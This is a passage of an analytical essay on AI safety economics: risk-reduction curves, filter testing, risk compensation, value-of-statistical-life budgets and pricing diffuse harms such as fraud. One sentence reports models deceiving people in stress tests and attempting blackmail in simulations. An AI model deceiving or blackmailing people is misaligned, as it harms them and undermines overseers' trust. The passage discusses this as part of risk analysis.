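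The earlier reassurance about rough estimates of harm therefore depends on which curve safety work follows. On the slower curve, underestimating the harm tenfold costs society about $1.5 billion, compared with $670 million on the faster one, and overestimating it tenfold costs about $470 million, compared with $140 million. A good estimate of the harm is worth paying more for if safety work follows the slower curve.

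There is good reason to expect something like the slower curve, because a release can go wrong in many ways and some are easier to prevent than others. Suppose that half the risk has a k of $50 million, the other half has a k of $500 million, and each dollar works on both halves at once. Spending $200 million removes 98% of the easy half but a third of the hard half, which leaves $344 million of expected harm. That is close to the slower curve's $333 million and far from the original curve's $135 million. Uncertainty about k has the same effect on the average, because the cases where safety work turns out to be less effective make up more and more of the remaining risk. If a developer finds that each new round of red-teaming costs the same but fixes a smaller share of the remaining problems, the original curve is too optimistic.

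### From test results to the chance of catastrophe

Most evidence that a safeguard works comes from testing a model on a set of dangerous requests or tempting situations, before and after adding the safeguard, and counting the failures. The drop in failures on that test can differ greatly from the drop in the probability of catastrophe.

Suppose a filter costs $10 million and cuts the share of dangerous requests that a model answers from 20% to 2%. For an attacker with one try, the chance of success falls by 90%. An attacker with 100 independent tries was almost certain to succeed before and still has an 87% chance, a drop of only 13%. If this kind of misuse accounts for 30% of the risk in the example release, the filter removes $270 million of expected harm in the first case and about $40 million in the second. The filter is worth buying either way, but a developer who assumed one try when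 attackers had 100 would greatly underestimate the remaining risk.

Layered safeguards can remove less risk than their individual failure rates suggest, because they may fail on the same attacks. Three filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were unrelated. But if a single trick defeats all three in 5% of attacks, the combined failure rate is at least 5%.

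Tests may also differ from real use in ways that make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Anthropic's researchers have seen models deceive people in stress tests and attempt blackmail in simulated settings. The Financial Express notes that these results do not show that today's systems pose an immediate threat of extinction. By the same reasoning, a model that stops misbehaving in a simulation may still be unsafe outside it.

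Linking a test result to the risk of catastrophe requires an estimate for every step between them. For a deliberate epidemic, somebody has to try, the model has to give useful help, that help has to turn a failure into a success, and the authorities have to fail to contain the outbreak. The probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of these four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A filter test measures only the second. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the third. He told Scripps News that building a virus depends on sequence, temperature and ordering, and that one piece out of place ruins the whole. If he is right, both the starting risk and the value of the filter are lower than the model's answers alone suggest.

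Safety engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have methods for tracing such routes from a loss back to its causes. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) finds that frontier developers describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method of this kind. Even with a complete list of routes, a developer would need to estimate the probability of each step.

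A developer could estimate some of those probabilities from smaller accidents. If a safeguard made real AI-assisted intrusions rarer, and intrusions were an early step towards an attack on a power grid, the developer would have evidence from outside the laboratory. The inference fails when large and small accidents have different causes. Forecasters in the institute's survey most often expected the smaller disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and a safeguard that prevents those may do nothing to prevent the release of an engineered virus.

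### When a developer responds to better safety

A risk-reduction curve assumes that the developer makes the model safer and changes nothing else. But the developer might respond to the added safety by releasing a more capable model or deploying the model more widely. Economists call this risk compensation. The best-known example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 claim that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

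Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* works out the logic for a single AI company. People outside the company do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). The company values a catastrophe at zero and a safe outcome at C + b, where b is the value it puts on life without the new AI. It therefore chooses C to maximise

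(C + b)·e^(−C/S)

One more unit of C adds 1 to the value of a safe outcome but lowers the chance of getting it by a proportion 1/S. The company stops when the two balance, at C = S − b. With b set at 1, the results are:

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if C had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

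Safety work makes a catastrophe more likely here because it leads the company to deploy more. At S = 1 the company would deploy nothing and there would be no risk, but each improvement after that tempts it to deploy more. If b is zero, meaning the company thinks life without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, the chance of safety is 37% whatever S is. More safety work makes a catastrophe less likely only if the company thinks life without AI is worse than a catastrophe.

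The result depends on greater capability always bringing further gains. If raising C above 3 brings no benefit, raising S from 4 to 10 lifts the chance of safety from 47% to 74%, because the company has no reason to raise C any further. Trammell gives the example of aircraft. Early safety improvements led people to start flying, which exposed them to crashes, but later improvements made each flight much safer because passengers would gain very little from reckless flying.

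Compensation also requires a company that is holding back out of fear. One reader objected that AI companies weren't holding back much, so better safety would have little restraint to undo. Trammell largely agreed but thought that this could well change as systems became more dangerous. Anthropic's disclosure that it held back the training of a new model over security concerns suggests that at least some restraint now exists. If the company takes time to respond to the safety work, that work also gives some real protection in the meantime. The response depends on how safe the company believes its model to be. If it overestimates the safety work done by a factor of two, then at S = 2 it chooses C = 3 instead of 1, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 22%. An evaluation that reveals hidden danger has the opposite effect.

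Research on other risks suggests that compensation is usually partial. doc.surf's *Risk compensation*, an online reference page, reports that a reanalysis of Peltzman's data found numerous errors, and that later studies in many settings generally found that riskier behavior offset less than half of the safety gain. Trammell also thinks partial compensation is most likely, but he warns that slow responses are easy to miss. The evidence for a large effect is strongest in NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster can win the race. AI companies competing to be first may be more like racing drivers than commuters.

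Suppose the developer's response cancels 40% of the risk reduction from the safety work in the example release. The best budget then falls from $230 million to $179 million, and the remaining expected harm rises from $100 million to $500 million. Some of that increase may be worth accepting, because a more capable or more widely used model also brings more benefits, which count in the release test. But the developer gets a share of those benefits, while outsiders bear most of the added risk.

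A company can also respond by doing less safety work of its own. After the Hugging Face break-in, some people in AI safety argued in September 2026 that safety work should be judged only after companies have adjusted to it. They said a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it has no more commercial value to the company than a dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity pays for work that the company would have bought anyway, the company saves the money and the risk doesn't change. This can happen even if a developer follows the marginal rule perfectly. If outsiders do $100 million of the work in the example, the developer's best budget falls from $230 million to $130 million, and the remaining risk is still 1 in 10,000.

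This displacement doesn't happen when outsiders pay for something the company would never have bought, or when a law or contract fixes the company's own spending. It is only partial when the gift is larger than the company's planned budget. If a company meant to spend $50 million and outsiders do $100 million of the same work, total spending still doubles even if the company cuts its own to zero.

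The same people also argued that visible incidents frighten companies and governments into more safety work, which leads to fewer incidents, less fear and eventually less safety work. Preventing a minor incident may therefore do little for safety in the long run, and could even do harm if that incident would have led to a treaty or a strict law. This holds only if the incident is survivable and people learn the right lesson from it. The argument also doesn't apply to safety work that doesn't affect how many incidents people see, such as research on how to verify a treaty. Warning incidents offer no protection once an AI system is capable enough that its first serious failure is the catastrophe.

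## Valuing the lives at risk

The spending rule needs a dollar figure for the harm as well as a probability. In the worst AI catastrophes, most of the harm would be deaths. Lives have no market price, but people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and governments have long used those payments to decide which safety rules are worth their cost.

### What people pay for a little more safety

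The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the sum people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, 100,000 people would pay $100 each, on average, to lower their risk of dying next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would be expected to prevent one death among them, and together they would pay $10 million for it, so their VSL is $10 million. The VSL is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

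Economists estimate how people trade money against the risk of death by asking them or by observing their choices, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* People buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and they demand higher wages for dangerous jobs. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe one, the workers who take it are trading risk for money at $10 million per expected death. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European agencies on surveys. Wages are imperfect evidence, since workers may misjudge the danger or have no safer job available.

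The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for inflation and income growth, currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The EPA recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, adjusted to the year of the analysis, regardless of the age or income of the people at risk. The $10 million used in much of the literature is therefore a little low by current American standards.

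EPA (2024) guidelines explain that estimates of the value of reducing deadly risks should ideally be based on the people a policy protects and the kind of risk it reduces. In practice, analysts have too little time and money for that, so they borrow existing estimates. Using the wages of people in dangerous jobs to value protection from an AI catastrophe is an unusually large extrapolation.

Leaving out a dollar value for lives has drawbacks too. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses avoided by cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considered its past estimates too uncertain. The agency told NPR that it still considers the health benefits. But the cost to industry still appears in dollars, and Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University,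 argues in WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented", according to Carrier Management (2026).

If each death is valued at $10 million, the $1 trillion of harm in the example release corresponds to 100,000 deaths. At the same value, a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the event in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, would do $8.3 quadrillion of harm, far more than the world could ever pay. The rule multiplies this sum by a small probability, but a value based on small risks to individuals may still not apply to a catastrophe this large.

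### Jones's budget for society

The best-known attempt to apply the VSL to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones uses this to show that societies will give up a lot to avoid death on this scale, without claiming that the response was the right size. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk as Covid did. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

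His model has one representative person with an income of y, who divides it between consumption, c, and reducing the risk of extinction, x. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·βV, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best choice satisfies

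u′(c) = −δ′(x)·βV

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of survival. This is the marginal rule again, except that giving up each additional dollar takes away more satisfaction as consumption shrinks.

Jones rearranges the condition into a product of three numbers. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, then

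s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that this is at least 0.01, and he takes the risk to be 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The quick estimate is therefore 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

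For a fuller answer, he uses a risk-reduction curve with the same shape as the example release's, including a floor for the risk that no money can remove. In his baseline, extinction has a 1% chance of happening at the end of a ten-year period, half of that risk is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He reduces the value of life to roughly 120 years of consumption because people would be ten years older by then and he discounts the future by about 1% a year. He gives no weight to people not yet born.

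| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
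| Some weight on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is smaller than in the baseline whether safety work is less effective or more effective, as it was when k varied in the example release. In the last row, Jones adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice an average living person's remaining years, since a newborn has a whole life ahead. That triples what is at stake and nearly doubles the budget.

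Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, such as a starting risk between 0% and 2% and a removable share between none and all of that risk. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

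In Jones's approximate test, the best budget is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years in the period, and the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3. The best budget can therefore be zero if the risk is small or safety work does little to reduce it.

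The 33.1% is the share of Jones's chosen combinations of assumptions that produce a zero. A different choice of ranges would change that share, so it is not a one-in-three chance that safety spending is useless.

### Adding up ten years of spending

The baseline budget looks far too large. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. By Jones's own figures, removing the full 1% risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP, so removing a third of it is worth about 0.4, a quarter of the cost.

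The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, which makes the benefit ten times too large. If the value of life is divided by ten to match, the first dollar in the baseline buys only about 42 cents of protection, and the best budget is zero. The published 15.8% then applies to a starting risk of 10%, and the 8.3% to a starting risk of 5%. The quick estimate of 1.8% falls to 0.18% a year.

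This correction undermines the headline numbers, but it doesn't show that society should spend nothing. The corrected result of zero spending depends heavily on the assumption that halving the removable risk takes a whole year of GDP, about $31 trillion in the United States. If a tenth of that were enough, the recommended spending after the correction would be about 2% of GDP a year. If a hundredth were enough, it would be about 0.5%, or some $170 billion a year.

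Jones's ranges exclude cases in which ordinary safety work is this cheap. Even in his most optimistic runs, halving the removable risk costs about 15% of a year's GDP, or more than $4 trillion. He varied the effectiveness figures widely, which is a fair response to uncertainty, but nobody had measured them.

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raised a related doubt in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, where he put two question marks beside the effectiveness figure of 0.01. He nonetheless praised Jones for tackling an important problem without waiting for data. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses its own model and reaches a similar conclusion, that even a low probability of extinction justifies massive spending on safety. It also finds that in some cases a representative person would prefer not to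 develop the technology at all.

Lashkari also questions whether society can buy mitigation separately from AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main sacrifice for safety is lost AI services, and a spending figure is the wrong kind of answer. But developers can already buy better security and tests, which lower at least some of the risk of misuse without stopping progress.

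### Whether the value stretches to everyone dying

Most estimates of the VSL come from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the EPA's rules typically cut people's annual risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000. A 1% risk is at least ten times larger. People who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. Jones's model allows for this, since each dollar given up matters more as consumption falls. His shortcut, which ignores that effect and also simplifies the curve, gives 40% of GDP in the baseline instead of 15.8%. The problem is much smaller for a single AI release that adds a tiny risk to each person.

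A harder question is whether extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examines US spending on another threat that could kill everyone, an asteroid impact. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending, including a successful 2022 test of deflecting an asteroid, lowered the chance of the American population being wiped out over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That is roughly $750,000 per expected American death avoided, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's calculation.

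Chevalier offers two explanations. The public may really think extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or it may want more protection but find very small probabilities hard to judge. A 2023 survey she cites slightly supports the second. Only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% wanted it to be the agency's highest priority. Countries may also spend too little because they hope others will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects every country.

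Her calculation is better evidence of what governments do than of what lives are worth. She accepts that Jones's figures may be a correct guide to what governments should spend, if extinction is as bad as all the individual deaths added together. But extinction may be worse than that. People tend to pay more to avoid deaths they dread, such as deaths from cancer, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same should apply to deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Besides their own deaths, many people would also mind losing everyone they know and everything humanity has made.

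The VSL also depends on income, because richer people can pay more for safety. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half the American ones, roughly in line with GDP per person. Using national values for a worldwide catastrophe would count a death in a poor country as a much smaller loss than a death in a rich one. That makes some sense when a poor country is deciding how much of its own money to spend on road safety instead of food, but much less when a rich company's product endangers people who had no say in its release. American agencies already refuse to vary the value by income within the country, so a developer could reasonably use one value for everyone. An analyst who prefers national values can show how much the choice changes the budget.

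Finally, the VSL covers only deaths. Multiplying deaths by $10 million leaves out the other outcomes Lashkari lists as possible catastrophes, including mass unemployment and the concentration of political power in a few hands.

### Shulman and Thornley's ordinary case for prevention

Jones imagines one person deciding for a whole society. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask whether a set of government programmes would pass the cost-benefit tests that American agencies already use. The programmes include vaccines and protective equipment against future pandemics, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. The aim is to prevent global catastrophes, which Shulman and Thornley define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They expect the programmes to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

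They begin with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next century: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, and about a 1% chance that a given American will die in such a catastrophe within ten years. They assume the programmes would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

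Since a global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, that cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, it saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest figure in DOT's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the benefit comes only at the end of the decade and is discounted by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today. This exceeds the $400 billion cost, even counting only American lives. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

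These inputs are deliberately cautious. The benefits are more than 20 times the costs if we use DOT's main VSL of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3%, and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate.

The weak point is again effectiveness. To defend the 0.1 points, they ask readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and claim that the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This figure is a judgment, though the programmes would still break even at about 0.06 points. It is also far more optimistic than Jones's baseline curve, on which $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.0045 points. The two analyses value a life at similar sums and differ mainly in how much they assume safety spending reduces risk.

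Shulman and Thornley allot up to $10 billion of the $400 billion to AI safety and governance, and most of the rest to pandemics. On their cautious figures, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. This is much more plausible than the claim that the full $400 billion could lower it by 0.1 percentage points. But the programmes could be worth funding as a whole even if the AI work were not.

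### From a national budget to one release

Neither analysis estimates how much a developer should spend on one model. Chevalier points out that Jones doesn't name who would do the spending, and she treats national governments as the natural candidates. In an interview with Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). That is more than nine times Anthropic's annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. A developer also can't set its budget by scaling a national budget to its own size, because much of the money would go to things that no developer controls, such as monitoring for new diseases, and because some models add far more risk than others.

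A developer can, however, use the VSL to estimate the harm better in its own calculation. Dividing the experts' 1% forecast equally among releases gave each a starting risk of 1 in 9,000, which justified a safety budget of about $11 million when the harm was $1 trillion. The table instead uses a value of $10 million for each of the 830 million deaths in that forecast, and then $1 million to allow for lower incomes in most of the world.

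| Value per life | Total harm | Best budget, original curve | Best budget, slower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $8,300 trillion | $913m | $9.5bn |
| $1 million | $830 trillion | $683m | $2.9bn |

Both curves still have k at $100 million. On the original curve, a tenfold change in the value of a life moves the budget by only $230 million, so disagreement about that value hardly matters. On the slower curve, the same change moves the budget by a factor of three. On both curves, the budget depends more on whether the death toll is 100,000 or 830 million than on whether a life is valued at $1 million or $10 million. Even the 0.08% risk that experts gave for slow progress, which justified no spending when the harm was $1 trillion, justifies about $660 million on the original curve with a VSL of $10 million.

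### How much weight future people should have

All these calculations, apart from one row of Jones's table, leave out people who don't exist yet. Longtermists, who think that improving humanity's long-term future should be a high priority, consider this a serious mistake. Humanity might recover from a catastrophe that killed nine-tenths of the population, but extinction would also prevent all later lives. If humanity could survive for many thousands of years, the people yet to be born would greatly outnumber those alive now. Many longtermists conclude that future lives should account for most of the value in these calculations.

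People who reject this often deny that failing to create a happy person is a loss to anyone. Others think it is a loss, but a smaller one than killing someone who already exists. Ordinary discounting also removes most of the weight of future lives. At 7% a year, $1 million of benefit in a century is worth about $1,150 today. Discounting money this way makes sense because money invested now will grow, but it is much less obvious that a death matters less because it happens later.

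Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but don't want governments to base policy on it. They argue that if losing the future would be an overwhelming loss, then even a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction would justify extreme sacrifices by the living, such as much higher taxes, less medical care and slower progress on useful technology. Voters would reject such a policy. A longtermist can reply that future people have no vote, so their unpopularity with present voters doesn't affect how much they matter. That is a good reply on the ethical question, but a government still needs voters' support to stay in office.

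They also argue that the extra sacrifice would achieve little, because the best ways to reduce the risk of extinction already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures have less risk left to remove. In their example, one measure halves the chance of an outbreak of an engineered disease, and another halves the chance that an outbreak ends in extinction. If the risk of extinction starts at 1%, either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other removes only a quarter of a point.

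How much this settles depends on the risk-reduction curve. For the release with a starting risk of 1 in 9,000 and a VSL of $10 million, suppose that counting future people multiplies the harm by 1,000, even after allowing for catastrophes from which humanity recovers. The best budget then rises from $913 million to $1.6 billion on the original curve, and from $9.5 billion to about $304 billion on the slower one. Shulman and Thornley claim that returns diminish steeply, which amounts to saying that safety work is more like the original curve, but the mixture of easy and hard risks described earlier is a reason to doubt this.

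Future people matter even more to the release test when some of the risk is irremovable. In the earlier example, multiplying the $500 million of irremovable expected harm by 1,000 gives $500 billion, and few releases could bring benefits that large. A longtermist would have to count the benefits to future people too, such as cures that arrive sooner or a model that helps prevent some other disaster. But the harm would usually grow more than the benefits, because extinction is permanent and a cure delayed by a year still arrives.

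As a compromise, Shulman and Thornley propose counting whatever living people are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for anyone alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. This gives future people some weight without asking voters to pay more than they want to. But the amount depends on how much living people care about future people, and someone who thinks future people matter in their own right will find $5 far too low.

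## Valuing diffuse harms that no market prices

An AI release can do great harm without killing anyone. Suppose a new model makes fraud slightly easier, and 200 million people each lose $5 as a result. The total loss is $1 billion, as much as the expected harm from catastrophe in the example release, but no victim would find it worth suing over $5.

This loss could change the decision to release far more than it changes the safety budget. If safety work in the example does not reduce the extra $1 billion of harm, the best budget stays at $230 million, but the benefits needed to justify release rise from $330 million to $1.33 billion. If the same work reduces fraud as fast as it reduces the risk of catastrophe, the best budget rises to $300 million and the benefits needed rise to $400 million.

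These figures count the victims' losses in full. An economist could object that the stolen money has only moved to the thieves, so society loses only what people waste on attack and defence. Counting the full loss means giving the thieves' gain no weight, which is an ethical choice, though not a controversial one.

### Eight kinds of cost to outsiders

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) sort AI's possible externalities into eight groups. To find out which ones a tax could address, they also consider who bears each cost and what makes it hard to measure.

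| Source of harm | Who bears the cost | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and water for computing | Residents near data centres | AI is hard to separate from other computing |
| Replacement of workers | Workers and governments | It can look like ordinary productivity growth |
| Emissions, resource use and electronic waste | Ecosystems, nearby communities and future resource users | Damage varies by place, and AI's share is hard to trace |
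| False content | Users, platforms and public institutions | Harm is diffuse and hard to link to one output |
| Biased decisions | Members of protected groups | Individual cases are hard to see or link to one system |
| Use and leaking of private data | The people the data describes | Harm may stay hidden until somebody misuses the data |
| Cyberattacks | Firms, governments and infrastructure operators | Nobody knows in advance what attackers will exploit |
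| Catastrophic risk | Society and future generations | Both probability and size are speculative |

The list isn't meant to be complete. It has no entry for citizens losing control over their government, and it includes lost trust only as part of the harm from false content. The entry on catastrophe does include a harm that people suffer even if no catastrophe happens, because they live with the fear of one and pay for precautions.

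Some of the costs in the table are partly transfers, so adding up all eight rows without checking for transfers would exaggerate the social cost. If a data centre bids up the price of electricity, residents pay more but power companies receive more. Society as a whole loses when a utility builds capacity for a data centre that never uses it, or when the data centre takes scarce water at a price that covers only the pipes and pumps. Similarly, Faivre and Cen don't consider the replacement of workers an externality in itself, but they think that on a large scale it could have wider effects, such as weaker consumer spending.

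### Four ways to value a harm without a price

The most direct method is to ask people. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, asked American households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median answer was about $31 per household, or about $2.8 billion across the country, even though most households were thousands of miles from the damage.

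A similar survey could value polluted information. Researchers would ask people how much they would pay each year for a specific change, such as one fewer convincing fake article a day in their news feed. The answers would need careful checking, because nobody has to hand over the money and people often offer about as much for a small improvement as for a much larger one. Researchers could also ask how much people would demand to put up with the fake articles. People usually name a higher sum when asked this, partly because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. Which question is fairer depends on whether people have a right to a news feed without the fakes.

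Surveys would be a poor way to value weakened political control. People who have been manipulated may not know it, so they can't report what they have lost. Others may refuse to put a price on their say in how the country is run, and researchers cannot add a refusal to a total. Faivre and Cen raise a similar objection to taxing privacy loss and discrimination, because a price may suggest that some amount of violation is acceptable.

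People's behaviour also shows how much they will pay to avoid a harm, just as the extra pay that workers require for dangerous jobs is used to estimate the value of a statistical life. If customers pay $60 a year for a service that they believe halves their risk of identity theft, halving that risk is worth at least $60 a year to them. This method works only where people understand a danger and can buy protection from it. It could be used to value exposure to fraud but not a loss of trust in elections, because no household can buy a more trustworthy election.

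An analyst could estimate the harm from cyberattacks by adding up what victims spend on repair and defence, including restored systems, legal fees, insurance and extra security. To work out how much of this spending one model caused, the analyst would also have to estimate what the victims would have spent without it. The total may be too high if someone repairs a system that was not worth repairing. More often it is too low, because it omits damage that nobody can repair, such as the loss of privacy when a hospital's medical records leak.

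Finally, an analyst can use a damage function, a formula that converts the amount of some cause into damage in money. For fraud, the cause might be the number of scam messages, and the analyst would need records of losses from times or places where that number differed. Nobody could fit a damage function to a permanent loss of human control over AI, because it has never happened.

### How the United States priced a tonne of carbon

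The most ambitious use of damage functions is to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm to society from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. Like the harms in the table, climate damage is spread across a vast number of people, and no victim can trace it to a particular source of emissions.

The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) divides the calculation into four steps. Analysts first project the world's population, income and emissions up to 2300. They then use a climate model to estimate how much warming additional emissions would cause. Next, they use damage functions to estimate the monetary cost of that warming's effects, such as lower harvests, worse health and flooded property. Finally, they discount each future year's damage back to the year of the emissions and add up the results.

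The EPA repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. It averaged the results from three damage functions and used three starting discount rates. The results included a small chance of very large damage, which a single best guess would have left out.

The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how the official values changed between administrations. The table shows its figures, except the 2% value for 2023, which comes from the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. All but the 2019 values are for emissions in 2030.

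| Published | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value per tonne | In dollars of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $50 | 2007 |
| 2019 | United States only | 7% | $1 | 2016 |
| 2019 | United States only | 3% | $8 | 2016 |
| 2021 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $89 | 2020 |
| 2023 | Worldwide | 2.5% | $140 | 2020 |
| 2023 | Worldwide | 2% | $230 | 2020 |
| 2023 | Worldwide | 1.5% | $380 | 2020 |

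Between 2021 and 2023, new evidence and methods raised the value at a 2.5% discount rate from $89 to $140. Lowering the rate to 1.5% raised it much further, to $380. The rate has this effect because so much of the damage is far in the future. A loss of $1 million a century from now counts as about $226,000 today at 1.5% but only $52,000 at 3%.

The choice of whose losses to count matters about as much. At a 3% rate, the 2019 value for damage within the United States was $8. The worldwide value that the government used from 2021, also at a 3% rate, was about six times as high, at $51 according to Mondaq's *The social cost of greenhouse gas emissions*. Supporters of worldwide values argue that damage abroad can hurt Americans too, and that other countries are more likely to cut emissions that harm America if America does the same for them. Critics doubt that other countries will fully reciprocate.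 According to the Institute for Policy Integrity, a federal court rejected the earlier valuations that left out damage abroad.

The Heritage Foundation (2025) objects that the models behind these values are highly sensitive to their assumptions. The table supports that criticism, but much of the variation comes from how much weight is given to future people and to foreigners, which are ethical choices that better climate science would not settle. An AI developer would have to make the same choices. Discounting would make little difference to fraud within a year or two of release, but ignoring victims abroad could remove most of the harm from the calculation.

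The federal government no longer has an official social cost of carbon. An executive order in January 2025 disbanded the group of agencies that had set the common values and withdrew the group's work. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) then told agencies that they would need to put a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where the law requires agencies to consider emissions, the guidance told them to count only domestic effects unless the law requires more.

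In February 2026 the EPA also withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which had supported nearly all its mandatory limits on those gases. The National Law Review's *EPA Rescinds 2009 Endangerment Finding and Repeals Vehicle GHG Standards* (2026) reports that the agency based the withdrawal on the limits of its legal authority, not on a lack of scientific evidence. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* notes that the courts may not accept a complete retreat from regulating these gases.

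### What a social cost of AI would need

A social cost of AI would need a unit comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide. A tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted, because the gas mixes through the atmosphere. The harm from a million words of AI output depends on whether they are homework help or fraudulent email. Faivre and Cen consider taxing tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), computing time and electricity. Companies can count all of these, but none closely tracks harm from misuse. Even a litre of water consumed by a data centre does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one.

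AI also lacks a counterpart to the climate model. To value the harm from a false article, an analyst would have to predict how many people will see it, how many will believe it and what they will do as a result. These relationships may change as people get used to AI. Readers who see many fakes might become harder to fool, or they might stop believing true reports as well, which would be a different harm.

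The third gap is in the record of damages. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Better reporting could fill this gap much sooner for fraud than for damage to trust in institutions, because fraud victims know roughly how much money they lost.

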